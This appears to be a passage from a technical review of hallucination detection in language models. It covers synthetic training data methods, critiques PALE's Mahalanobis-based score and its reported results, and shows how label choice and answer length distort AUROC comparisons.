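HaluEval lists its error types in the prompt, while PALE and the rewriting method leave the choice to the model. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this choice and the style of the answers matter.

Real replies, 1,000 from each of three collections of conversations, were treated as true. A person chose three types of error: nonsensical replies, replies that mix up the people or things discussed, and irrelevant content. For each type, a model wrote three false candidates per conversation. A judge model scored each candidate from 1 to 10, giving higher scores to replies that were both more hallucinated and more plausible, and the program kept the highest-scoring one for each type. This produced 3,000 false replies for every 1,000 true ones.

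To help the generator match the style of the real replies, a language model read them in batches and noted features such as tone and length. It then merged these notes, also in batches, into a short list of guidelines for the generator's prompt. The guidelines brought the false replies 7% to 12% closer to the real ones on several measures of the distance between two bodies of text.

Detectors trained on this data had an average F1 of 0.938, compared with 0.613 for language models given only instructions and a few examples. This comparison strongly favours the trained detectors, because the same model wrote the errors in the training and test data, using the same prompts.

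In a second, more informative comparison, the team removed one part of the recipe at a time from the training data and tested each detector on errors made with the full recipe. Average F1 fell by 0.008 without the style guidelines and by 0.082 without the chosen error types. Choosing the error types therefore mattered about ten times as much as matching the style, though the test contained those same types. Choosing them would help less if a user could not predict which errors a chatbot will make.

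### Planting errors in documents

Starting from documents removes the need for a set of questions with answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, sampled 4,500 Wikipedia articles and had one model write tasks based on them, such as summaries, logic problems and maths problems. Another model completed the tasks, and the team's program then altered the results in several ways:

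- It replaced a detail in the answer, for example "red rose" with "pink rose".
- It broke one step in a chain of reasoning.
- It made an exact figure vague, turning "3,900 people" into "nearly 4,000 people".
- It added distracting information to the source text, or deleted information that the answer relied on.

Deleting information from the source is a good way to avoid differences in style between true and false answers, because the answer stays the same. The source no longer supports it, so a detector has to compare the answer with the source. Counting vague figures as false is more debatable, since many readers would accept "nearly 4,000" as a fair summary of 3,900.

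Four models, including two specialised detectors, then checked whether each label was right. This filter is much stronger than PALE's because the models checked each answer against its source. Another step marked the sentences that contain errors, so a detector can learn to locate errors as well as flag them.

The team used the resulting 18,453 samples to train a detector with 4 billion parameters. Its average macro F1 over seven test sets was 0.797, compared with 0.767 for the same model before this training and 0.773 for Lynx, a detector twice its size. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 0.826 with only a prompt, so the main benefit of the method is a cheaper detector. The method applies only to answers that come with a source text.

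Altering correct material is still a common way to make such data. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) makes every hallucinated sample by altering a correct one, so each has a factual counterpart. The paper also tests detectors on outside data, but a language model again wrote the false answers on request in the part based on HaluEval. Good results on that part would be weak evidence that a detector catches natural hallucinations.

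### Steering the model instead of prompting it

A model can also produce false answers without being told to. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) added a vector to a model's hidden states as it wrote, to push it towards a chosen kind of bad output. In the simplest version, they calculated the vector from 128 pairs of bad and good examples by subtracting averages, as in the mass-mean probe.

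They then trained detectors on either steered or prompted examples of four kinds of output: answers unfaithful to a source, hallucinations, toxic text and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. With the best settings, steering beat prompting for all but toxic text. However, those settings were picked after the fact from 28 combinations of method and strength for each kind of output, which makes steering look better than it is. Steering beat prompting in only 29 of the 112 runs, and in only 2 of the 28 for hallucinations. Prompting is also simpler, so there is little reason here to replace it with steering for hallucinations.

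Stronger steering produced the intended kind of error more reliably, but it also made the answers less coherent and more alike. For unfaithful answers, the rate of successful steering correlated negatively with the resulting detector's AUROC (−0.57). Answers that contain the intended error can therefore still make poor training data if they are garbled or repetitive.

### A generator that adapts to its detector

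A detector may quickly learn to spot a fixed generator's errors and then gain nothing from seeing more of them. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, address this by training the generator and the detector in turns. Both start from the same small open model. The generator receives a question and source passages and writes a false answer, which the detector judges ten times at temperature 1. If the detector catches the error in a share r of these attempts, the generator's reward is

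R = 1 − r if r > 0, and R = 0 if r = 0.

An error that the detector catches in two of ten attempts scores 0.8, and one it catches in nine scores 0.1. An error it never catches scores 0, because the aim is to produce errors that are difficult but still possible to learn from.

The easiest way for the generator to get past the detector is to write a true answer. It therefore receives a reward only if its answer omits the reference answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the passages. Evasive answers also omit the reference answer, so they receive a penalty of −1.

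Without the two conditions, the generator earned high rewards, but none of the ten answers the team inspected was a hallucination. With all the checks in place, nine of ten were hallucinations. The samples are very small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

For the true answers, the original model answers from the passages, and a program filters the results against the reference answers. PALE lacks this step. Yang and colleagues don't use the reference answers as training examples because those answers are much shorter than a model's normal ones. The method depends on HotpotQA's reference answers, and in the main experiments the detector also started from human-labelled data, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as needing no external supervision.

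The team tested a 4-billion-parameter detector on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 tests that check claims against source documents. They also ran a version that kept the generator unchanged and gave the detector the same amount of training. They measured performance by average macro F1 score.

| Generator | Before self-play | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the detector | 0.825 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
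| Stays the same | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.736 |

The second round made the detector much worse when the generator was fixed, but still helped a little when the generator adapted. With the fixed generator, the detector had probably begun to rely on quirks of that generator's errors, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

The gains were also modest on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled model outputs. One round of self-play raised the F1 of a 7-billion-parameter detector from 0.789 to 0.805. A version that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict rose from 0.729 after one round to 0.743 after three, about the same as GPT-4o.

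PALE generates its answers and fits its detector only once, so the first round is the closer comparison. In that round, the fixed generator did almost as well as the adapting one. For a method like PALE, checking that the supposedly true answers are correct is probably a better use of effort than making the false ones harder to detect.

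## How PALE scores an answer

PALE's prompts produce one set of answers labelled true and another labelled false. Li and colleagues describe each set by the average and spread of its hidden states in a reader model, then score a new answer by comparing its distances from the two sets. They call the result the Contrastive Mahalanobis score, and they do not train a neural network on the labelled answers to compute it.

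### From labelled answers to two distributions

The preparation has five steps:

1. Run each question and answer through the reader model and reduce them to one vector z. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, z has 4,096 numbers.
2. Average the vectors of the true answers to get μ(true), and those of the false answers to get μ(false). Subtract each average from the vectors in its own set, which centres both sets on zero.
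3. Apply singular value decomposition to each set, as HaloScope does to its unlabelled answers, and keep only the k = 5 directions along which the vectors vary most.
4. From these directions, compute a covariance matrix for each set, C(true) and C(false), which records how widely the set spreads in each direction.
5. Treat each set as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) with that average and covariance.

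If the rows of a matrix Z are the N centred vectors of one set, the decomposition is Z = U S Vᵀ. The columns of V are the directions, and S holds their weights s(j). The covariance matrix is then

C = (1/N) ZᵀZ = (1/N) V S² Vᵀ,

so the variance along direction j is s(j)²/N.

Keeping only five directions from the decomposition (k = 5) greatly reduces how many numbers PALE has to estimate. A full covariance matrix for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and TruthfulQA supplies at most about 613 answers of each kind to estimate them from. With five directions, PALE estimates about 25,000 numbers per set, covering one average, five directions and five variances.

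### The distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a distribution, relative to how widely the distribution spreads in that direction:

MD(z; μ, C) = √((z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Along a single direction, this distance is the number of standard deviations between the point and the average. With several directions, it is √(Σ a(j)²/λ(j)), where a(j) is the point's offset from the average along direction j and λ(j) is the variance along it. Suppose an answer is 2 units from the average along a direction with a standard deviation of 4, and 1 unit away along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its distance is √(0.25 + 4) ≈ 2.06, and nearly all of that comes from the smaller offset, because the set varies little in that direction. HaloScope multiplies by each direction's weight instead of dividing by its variance, so the directions of greatest variation count most.

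PALE's score is the difference between two such distances. As printed, it is

δ = MD(z; μ(false), C(false)) − MD(z; μ(true), C(true)).

A score above a threshold τ, set at 0.15, marks the answer as a hallucination.

The score is closely related to the mass-mean probe. If both sets had the same covariance matrix C and the formula used squared distances, the difference would simplify to

2 θ · C⁻¹(z − m),

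where θ = μ(true) − μ(false) and m is the midpoint between the two averages. That is twice the number inside the corrected version of the mass-mean probe. What PALE adds is a separate covariance matrix for each set, which lets the boundary between true and false curve.

### Where the distance comes from

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced the distance in 1936 while studying how to compare skulls by their measurements. Its main use in machine learning has been to detect inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, such as a photograph of a truck shown to a network trained only to recognise animals.

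*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) fits a Gaussian to the internal features of each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. For a new input, the method finds the distance to the nearest class at each layer and combines these distances across layers. A large combined distance means the input is unfamiliar.

The method works less well when the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reported an average AUROC of about 0.69 on such images, and about 0.80 after correcting the covariance matrix. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) subtracts a second distance, measured to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class. This removes the part of the distance that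 all inputs share, and it raised AUROC by up to 15 points on a set of genetic sequences.

Hallucinations are a hard case of the same kind. "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah" reads like an ordinary sentence and differs from the true one by a single word, so distance from familiar text is a poor guide to whether an answer is false. PALE also subtracts one distance from another, but its second Gaussian describes false answers, so the score measures which of two known groups an answer resembles more.

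Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) point out another obstacle in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs need averages over the training data, but a language model's training data are often secret and always enormous, and a small sample may be biased. One of their own detectors needs an average hidden state. When they estimated it from the training questions of a multiple-choice set, the detector's AUROC on that set's validation questions was 0.628, slightly below the 0.632 of a simple measure based on token probabilities. Deriving the average from the weights of the model's output layer instead raised AUROC to 0.661.

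PALE computes its averages from answers it prompts a model to write, so it doesn't need the original training data. But the averages are useful only if those answers occupy roughly the same regions as the answers the detector will later check.

More generally, measures of unfamiliarity or doubt don't reliably reveal hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 such measures on four tasks and three models. The link between these measures and hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

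### Why not train a classifier?

Li and colleagues argue that neural-network classifiers tend to overfit the hidden states of generated answers because these are sparse and low-dimensional compared with those of natural data. An overfitted classifier learns accidental features of its training examples and does badly on new ones.

The worry is reasonable, but the paper gives little support for it. The two works it cites are about predicting gene expression and factorising matrices, and neither concerns classifiers of hidden states. A vector from the reader model has 4,096 numbers whoever wrote the answer. "Low-dimensional" could mean that the generated answers vary along only a few directions, which is plausible if one prompt produced them all, but the paper doesn't measure this.

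The small number of examples is a better argument against a classifier like SAPLMA's, which has about 1.1 million weights, far more than some 1,200 TruthfulQA answers can determine. But logistic regression would need only about 4,100 weights, fewer parameters than PALE's two distributions have, so it would have been the natural alternative to test.

### The printed formula has the wrong sign

Suppose each hidden state were a single number. The true answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and the false answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new answer lies at 2.

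It is closer to the false average, 1 unit away compared with 2. But the false answers are tightly clustered, so 1 unit is two of their standard deviations, while 2 units is only one standard deviation for the true answers. The Mahalanobis distances are

- to the true set: |2 − 0|/2 = 1,
- to the false set: |2 − 3|/0.5 = 2.

By this measure, the answer belongs with the true ones. The printed formula gives δ = 2 − 1 = +1, which is above the threshold of 0.15. According to the paper's text, a high score means that the answer is closer to the false distribution and more likely to be a hallucination, so the detector would flag this answer. The formula and its interpretation contradict each other. Squaring the distances would not resolve this, since the score would be 4 − 1 = +3.

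The examples in the extended version of the paper fit the reverse order, true minus false. For the question about the buyer of Aixam, the correct answer, "Roseau, Minnesota", scores −0.213, while the wrong answers score 0.562 (Michigan) and 0.736 (Aix-les-Bains). For the publisher of Batwoman, the correct answer, DC Comics, scores −0.191. In this order, the answer in the one-axis example scores −1 and passes.

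The mistake is therefore probably in the formula, not the experiments. Reversing every score turns an AUROC of 0.73 into 0.27, and the team would have noticed a detector that did that much worse than chance. Anyone implementing PALE from the paper should still swap the two terms.

### What the difference of distances leaves out

Even with the right sign, the score is biased towards the more widely spread set. If the answer in the example were at 2.2, its distance would be 1.1 from the true set and 1.6 from the false set, so it would still count as true. But the false answers are packed so closely together that the false distribution is about twice as dense as the true one at that point (0.22 against 0.11). If true and false answers were equally common, the answer would have about a 67% chance of being false.

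A full comparison of the two Gaussians would include a term for their spread. With squared distances, that term is the same for every answer, so leaving it out shifts the best threshold but doesn't change AUROC. With unsquared distances, the order of the answers can change too. The AAAI version of the paper doesn't give a formula for the distance, so it is unclear whether PALE squares it.

The bias is stronger for answers that resemble neither set. An answer at 10 has a distance of 5 from the true set and 14 from the false one. The reversed formula gives it −9, a more confident "true" than the −6 for an answer at 0, exactly at the true average:

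| Position of the answer | Distance to true set | Distance to false set | True minus false | Verdict at τ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | −6 | true |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | true |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | hallucination |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | −9 | true |

Yet the answer at 10 is unlike anything in either set. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag it because both distances are large, but subtracting one distance from the other loses that information. The paper doesn't report which of PALE's two sets spreads more widely in practice.

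### Other gaps in the description

The paper gives two accounts of how an answer becomes a vector. In the method section, the vector is the average of the hidden states of all the tokens, but in the experimental settings it comes from only the last token. Both passages cite Azaria and Mitchell.

A more serious gap concerns C⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. A matrix built from five directions has no inverse in a space of 4,096 dimensions, because the variance in every other direction is zero and the distance formula would divide by zero. *Igeood* (2022) describes the usual remedy, a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions with no variance. Another remedy is to add a small number to every variance. The choice matters, but Li and colleagues mention neither.

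Suppose both sets have a standard deviation of 2 along a first axis and 0.5 along a second. The true answers average (0, 0), the false ones average (0, 3), and a new answer lies at (1, 3). Using both axes, its distance is about 6.0 from the true set and 0.5 from the false set, so it is clearly false. If k = 1, only the first axis remains, and with a pseudo-inverse both distances are 0.5, so the score is 0. The directions in which answers vary most may not be the ones that separate true from false. Adding a small number to the variances would bring the second axis back, but the score would then depend heavily on the number chosen.

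The extended version also reports how AUROC changes with the threshold τ, and gives 0.15 as the best value. AUROC can't depend on a threshold, because it summarises performance over all of them. The team may have plotted a different measure, such as accuracy, or used τ somewhere else in the method. They say they tuned both k and τ on a validation set, but don't say where it came from. If it contained real answers with labels, PALE needs some labelled answers after all, as HaloScope does.

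The paper also gets the name of one reader model wrong, calling it "LLaMA-3.1" in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Those are Llama 2 sizes, and the citation for the model is to the paper that introduced Llama 2. The small Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion parameters.

The version in the AAAI proceedings, published in March 2026, has the same formula, tables and interpretation of the formula's sign as the preprint. It omits the preprint's link to code and refers readers to the preprint instead.

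### The main results

Li and colleagues compared PALE with 11 other detectors on three small reader models. The table shows AUROC for PALE, HaloScope and whichever of the other ten did best.

| Reader model | Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "LLaMA-3.1-7B" | PALE | 0.732 | 0.802 | 0.579 | 0.853 |
| | HaloScope | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.555 | 0.784 |
| | Best other | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.785 |
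| OPT 6.7B | PALE | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| | HaloScope | 0.678 | 0.654 | 0.672 | 0.724 |
| | Best other | 0.651 | 0.715 | 0.713 | 0.750 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PALE | 0.837 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.728 |
| | HaloScope | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.675 |
| | Best other | 0.737 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.657 |

PALE has the highest score in ten of the twelve columns and beats HaloScope in all twelve. It needs only one answer per question, whereas the self-consistency checks in the comparison sample ten.

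The abstract gives PALE's lead over the competitive baseline as 6.55%. This is its average lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA across the three models, in AUROC points (one point is 0.01). The text attributes a 6.5% lead to the Llama model alone, but the lead is 3.04 points on Llama (73.20 against 70.16), 6.35 on OPT and 10.26 on Qwen. The 6.55-point average is fairly representative, since the average over all twelve comparisons is about 7 points.

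The lead on Llama could easily be chance. A quarter of TruthfulQA is only about 204 questions. If half of the answers were hallucinations, an AUROC of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.035, which is larger than the lead.

PALE scored lower than a baseline on two datasets, both times with the Llama model. On CoQA, lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share, scored 74.36 against PALE's 57.94. Five other baselines, all based on token probabilities or several samples, also outscored PALE on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, self-evaluation, which prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is true, scored 81.75 against PALE's 73.20.

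PALE's scores on TruthfulQA and TyDi QA rose by 0.4 to 2.3 points with larger versions of the three models. When GPT-4o graded the answers, PALE still outscored the baselines tested.

### A discrepancy with HaloScope's own results

Many of the baseline scores for "LLaMA-3.1-7B" are almost identical to those Du and colleagues had published for Llama 2 7B Chat in their HaloScope paper, although the scores for HaloScope itself differ.

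| Detector | Reported by | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Du and colleagues | 62.17 | 73.21 | 63.21 | 73.89 |
| | Li and colleagues | 62.16 | 73.18 | 63.24 | 73.87 |
| EigenScore | Du and colleagues | 51.93 | 73.98 | 71.74 | 46.36 |
| | Li and colleagues | 51.92 | 73.99 | 71.75 | 46.38 |
| Self-evaluation | Du and colleagues | 51.81 | 55.68 | 46.03 | 55.36 |
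| | Li and colleagues | 81.75 | 49.11 | 50.15 | 55.48 |
| HaloScope | Du and colleagues | 78.64 | 77.40 | 76.42 | 94.04 |
| | Li and colleagues | 70.16 | 76.13 | 55.47 | 78.38 |
| PALE | Li and colleagues | 73.20 | 80.17 | 57.94 | 85.34 |

Two different models would not produce eight scores for semantic entropy and EigenScore that agree to within 0.03 points. The simplest explanation is that the reader model was Llama 2, which also fits the sizes and the citation.

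If so, PALE's advantage on this model largely disappears. HaloScope's original scores are higher than PALE's on three of the four question sets, by 5 points on TruthfulQA, 18 on CoQA and 9 on TyDi QA. On OPT 6.7B, PALE still leads HaloScope's original scores, but only by 0.5 to 2 points, compared with 6 to 11 points in the PALE paper's table.

These two papers describe nearly the same set-up, including the share of questions reserved for testing and how answers are generated and graded. This makes the gap harder to explain, because such gaps often come from differences in set-up. *OpenHalDet* was built because detection papers use different models, prompts and decoding settings, which makes their scores hard to compare. A different random split could account for a few points on TruthfulQA, but hardly for 21 points on CoQA. Another possible cause is that HaloScope was rerun with poorly chosen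 settings, since it depends on settings, such as the layer, that are chosen using labelled answers.

The table's TruthfulQA score of 81.75 for self-evaluation seems likely to be a misprint. The method scored close to 50 on the other three question sets, and Du and colleagues measured 51.81 on TruthfulQA. If so, PALE does have the best TruthfulQA score in its own table. Another row may contain a copying error, since the SelfCheckGPT scores for the Llama model are within 0.02 points of the EigenScore ones on three of the four question sets.

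### Which parts of the method matter

Li and colleagues varied four parts of the method, mostly on TruthfulQA or the Llama model.

Training on both the true and false answers beat training on only the true ones by an average of 11.7% and only the false ones by 39.0%. The paper's other percentages are points of AUROC. If these are too, the score falls from 73 with both sets to about 61 with only the true answers and about 34 with only the false ones. A score of 34 is well below chance, so distance from the false set would rank natural answers backwards. If the percentages are relative, the scores are about 66 and 53, and the false answers alone are almost useless. On either reading, the true answers contribute much more, so it is more important that they really are true.

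Claude worked best as the generator model, though only by a little. The AAAI version refers readers to an appendix for these results, but the proceedings do not include that appendix.

PALE's AUROC rose from the first layer to about the eleventh, then fell in later layers. HaloScope's best layers were in the same range.

On all four question sets, the Contrastive Mahalanobis score did better than a classifier trained on the same data. The paper shows this only in a bar chart and doesn't describe the classifier's size or training, so a better classifier might have done as well. Du and colleagues found that a trained classifier did better than a score computed directly from the hidden states, though that score wasn't based on comparing labelled sets.

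## How labels and answer length distort the scores

A test can involve thousands of answers, so a program, rather than a person, usually labels them by comparing each one with a reference answer. Because the AUROC is computed from these labels, the program's mistakes can raise or lower a detector's score.

### How a program labels an answer

Researchers use three main kinds of comparison:

- Word overlap. ROUGE-L, a measure originally designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference.
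- Learned similarity. BLEURT is a small language model trained to rate how closely two texts match in meaning. Li and colleagues count an answer as true if its BLEURT similarity to the reference is above 0.5.
- A judging model. A large language model reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct.

If the answer has n words, the reference has r words and the shared sequence has c words, the usual version of ROUGE-L is

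F = 2c/(n + r).

An answer often counts as correct if F is at least 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this rule rejects a correct answer. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813". The model's answer has 12 words and shares one with the reference, so F = 2/13 ≈ 0.15 and the program labels it a hallucination. With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words fails, even if it is correct.

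Wrong answers can also pass. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answers "23 episodes", one of the two words matches, so F is 0.5.

One remedy is to use only the share of the reference that appears in the answer (c/r), which doesn't depend on the answer's length. But a model that answered "1811, 1812 or 1813" would then get full marks.

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared seven labelling methods with human ratings of 450 answers, each rated by four people. Models used as judges agreed best with the raters. The usual version of ROUGE-L agreed with them much less, and its best threshold varied with the task and how wordy the answers were.

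### Random errors and shared errors

Labelling mistakes do the least harm when they are random. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that if each label is wrong with probability p, the measured AUROC is

AUROC(noisy) = AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p.

If correct and wrong answers are equally common and 10% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.66. Both would look worse than they are, but the better one would still rank higher.

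The ranking of detectors can change if the same property of an answer affects both its label and the detector's score. Santilli and colleagues prove this in general and use length as their main example. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and half of the wrong answers and half of the correct ones are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.5, because length is unrelated to correctness here. Now suppose the labeling program labels all the wrong answers as hallucinations, but also the 25 long correct ones. Of the 75 answers labeled as hallucinations, 50 are long, while the 25 answers labeled as correct are all short. The detector's AUROC rises to 50/75 + ½ × 25/75 ≈ 0.83, although it still can't distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

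Many detectors depend on answer length. For example, the probability of a whole answer falls with every token. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and thirty give 0.04. Methods that use whole-answer probabilities, including one version of semantic entropy, can therefore be affected by length too.

### Testing the same detectors with different labels

Janiak and colleagues measured how much the choice of labels matters. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, each model gave one answer at temperature 0.1 for the detectors to assess, and ten more at temperature 1 for the methods that need several samples. The team then labelled the answers twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini as a judge.

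Three people rated 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as a check on which labels to trust. The judge and ROUGE each caught 96% of the answers that people considered false. But 74% of the judge's flags matched the human ratings, compared with 40% of ROUGE's, which gives F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.57.

The two methods can't have disagreed on all 200 answers, although the paper says they did. If they had, exactly one method would have caught each false answer, and the shares they caught would add up to 100%, not 191%. The sample probably still contained more disagreements than usual, which would make both methods look less accurate than they are on ordinary answers.

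The labels also differed greatly across the full set. When Mistral answered NQ-Open without example answers in its prompt, the judge accepted 39.0% of its answers, while ROUGE accepted only 7.8%. ROUGE therefore rejected at least four out of five of the answers the judge accepted.

The table shows AUROC on NQ-Open under both kinds of label. Perplexity is high when a model assigns low probabilities, on average, to the tokens of its answer. Effective rank, which the team adapted as a detector, measures how many directions an answer's hidden states spread across.

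| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE | Mistral, judge | Llama, ROUGE | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

The abstract reports performance drops of up to 45.9%. That figure is for perplexity with Mistral, and it comes from dividing the drop of 0.268 by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score gives 31%. Neither percentage is very informative, because guessing scores 0.5, not 0. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, which shrank from 0.352 to 0.084.

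Semantic entropy's score changed less. Averaged over the three question sets, it fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama, from 0.751 to 0.760. Perplexity's score also rose slightly for Llama, so replacing ROUGE doesn't lower every score. Scores fell most for Mistral, whose answers ROUGE rejected most often.

Perplexity may have done well on Mistral because low perplexity, normally a sign of confidence, predicted that an answer would be labeled a hallucination. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE tends to label long answers false. Every AUROC in the paper's tables is at least 0.5, which suggests that the team scored each detector in whichever direction worked better, so this reversed relationship could still have raised perplexity's score.

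The judge's labels also have a weakness, because the team counted refusals as hallucinations. Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included five example answers, and detectors got credit for flagging these obvious non-answers.

### Answer length as a detector

Janiak and colleagues tested six detectors on three question sets. With ROUGE labels, answer length scored higher on average than any of the detectors. It scored 0.908 for Mistral, compared with 0.817 for the best detector, and 0.790 for Llama, compared with 0.765.

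Repeating sentences in an answer can raise a detector's score, even though it doesn't change the facts in the answer. When the team duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. The paper doesn't name the detector, but 0.852 matches perplexity's score.

Length remained a useful signal under the judge's labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of Mistral's ten samples had a mean AUROC of 0.713, higher than every detector except semantic entropy (0.732). Semantic entropy had the higher average for both models, with or without examples, although the paper says length can match or exceed it. Length scored higher only for Mistral on SQuAD with examples, by 0.705 to 0.698.

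EigenScore's scores correlated more strongly with answer length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral) than semantic entropy's did (0.44 and 0.63). Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore using ROUGE-L labels, so some of its published advantage may come from length. Effective rank has a similar problem because a short answer has few hidden states, which can spread over only a few directions.

Santilli and colleagues found length even less useful with better labels. Their length baselines were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or learned similarity, but came last when the labels came from judging models. Length did better in Ielanskyi and colleagues' comparisons with labels from several judges, where it was among the best three of 14 methods 31% of the time, compared with 13% for EigenScore. The usefulness of length probably depends on the model and on how the prompt asks for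 an answer.

We should expect long answers to contain more errors. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with one claim is wrong 5% of the time, and an answer with ten claims contains an error 40% of the time. A model may also follow a mistake with more false claims that are consistent with it. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found that the hallucination rate of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its responses to 85% in the longest. Length can therefore be a legitimate signal for a detector. But a detector that relies on length can't tell a true long answer from a false one, and could be replaced by a word count, which takes much less computation.

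### When length and style reveal the label

In generated data, the false answers can be longer just because of how a model wrote them. HaluEval's prompt set a limit of about five words on the difference, but Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found a gap of about nine, with false answers averaging 11.2 words and right ones 2.3. In the PhantomDataset, which contains questions about companies' financial filings, false answers average 76.5 words and right ones 35.0, according to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026).

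Namjoo and colleagues measured how much such differences reveal. They trained a logistic regression on six features of an answer's wording:

- the number of negative words,
- whether the answer starts with one,
- the share of hedging words,
- the number of words,
- the average word length,
- how varied the vocabulary is.

Without the question as input, the classifier separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's question-answering set and 0.821 on MedHallu, a medical set with model-written false answers. Length alone gave 0.710 on MedHallu, so other features of style accounted for much of the difference between true and false answers.

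Human-written answers have the problem too. On TruthfulQA's pairs of reference answers, the classifier scored 0.715, mostly by counting negative words. Negative words are partly a legitimate signal, because the right reply to a question about a myth is often "No". But a detector that learned to treat negative sentences as correct would fail on other subjects.

Probes pick up on the wording and length of answers. Namjoo and colleagues trained probes on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, then tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negations, hedges and length typical of true ones. A probe on Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. On 131 ordinary pairs, it was right 63% of the time.

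The team then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that most reinforced the pattern, which left 476 of 790 and reduced the wording classifier's AUROC to 0.528. Training on the cleaned set raised the Llama probe's accuracy on the reversed pairs to 45%, with little change on ordinary ones. Accuracy on the reversed pairs improved for eight of the nine models tested, and the improvement was statistically significant for five. The cleaning helped, but at 45% accuracy the probe still didn't separate true answers from false ones in these pairs.

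### PALE under two kinds of label

The main PALE results use BLEURT labels. Janiak and colleagues did not test BLEURT, but they found that four other alternatives to ROUGE, including the learned measure BERTScore, also matched their judge's labels imperfectly. BLEURT labels may therefore also be biased by answer length.

It isn't clear whether a bias toward labeling long answers false would help PALE. Its prompt for true answers asks for "detailed" responses, while its prompt for false answers supplies the right answer, which is often short, as an example to imitate. If the true training answers are longer, PALE could learn to treat long answers as true, and the bias would lower its score. If the false training answers are longer, as in HaluEval, the bias would raise it. Including a detector that scores answers only by length would help settle this, but none of the 11 detectors in the comparison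 does so.

Li and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-4o as the judge, using TruthfulQA, TyDi QA and three of the 11 baselines. The table shows AUROC in percent for the model they call LLaMA-3.1-7B on TyDi QA, and the average over both question sets and all three reader models.

| Detector | TyDi QA, BLEURT | TyDi QA, GPT-4o | Average, BLEURT | Average, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 78.54 | 53.11 | 63.1 | 54.4 |
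| Contrast-consistent search | 76.82 | 54.61 | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| HaloScope | 78.38 | 76.53 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
| PALE | 85.34 | 80.50 | 78.5 | 77.9 |

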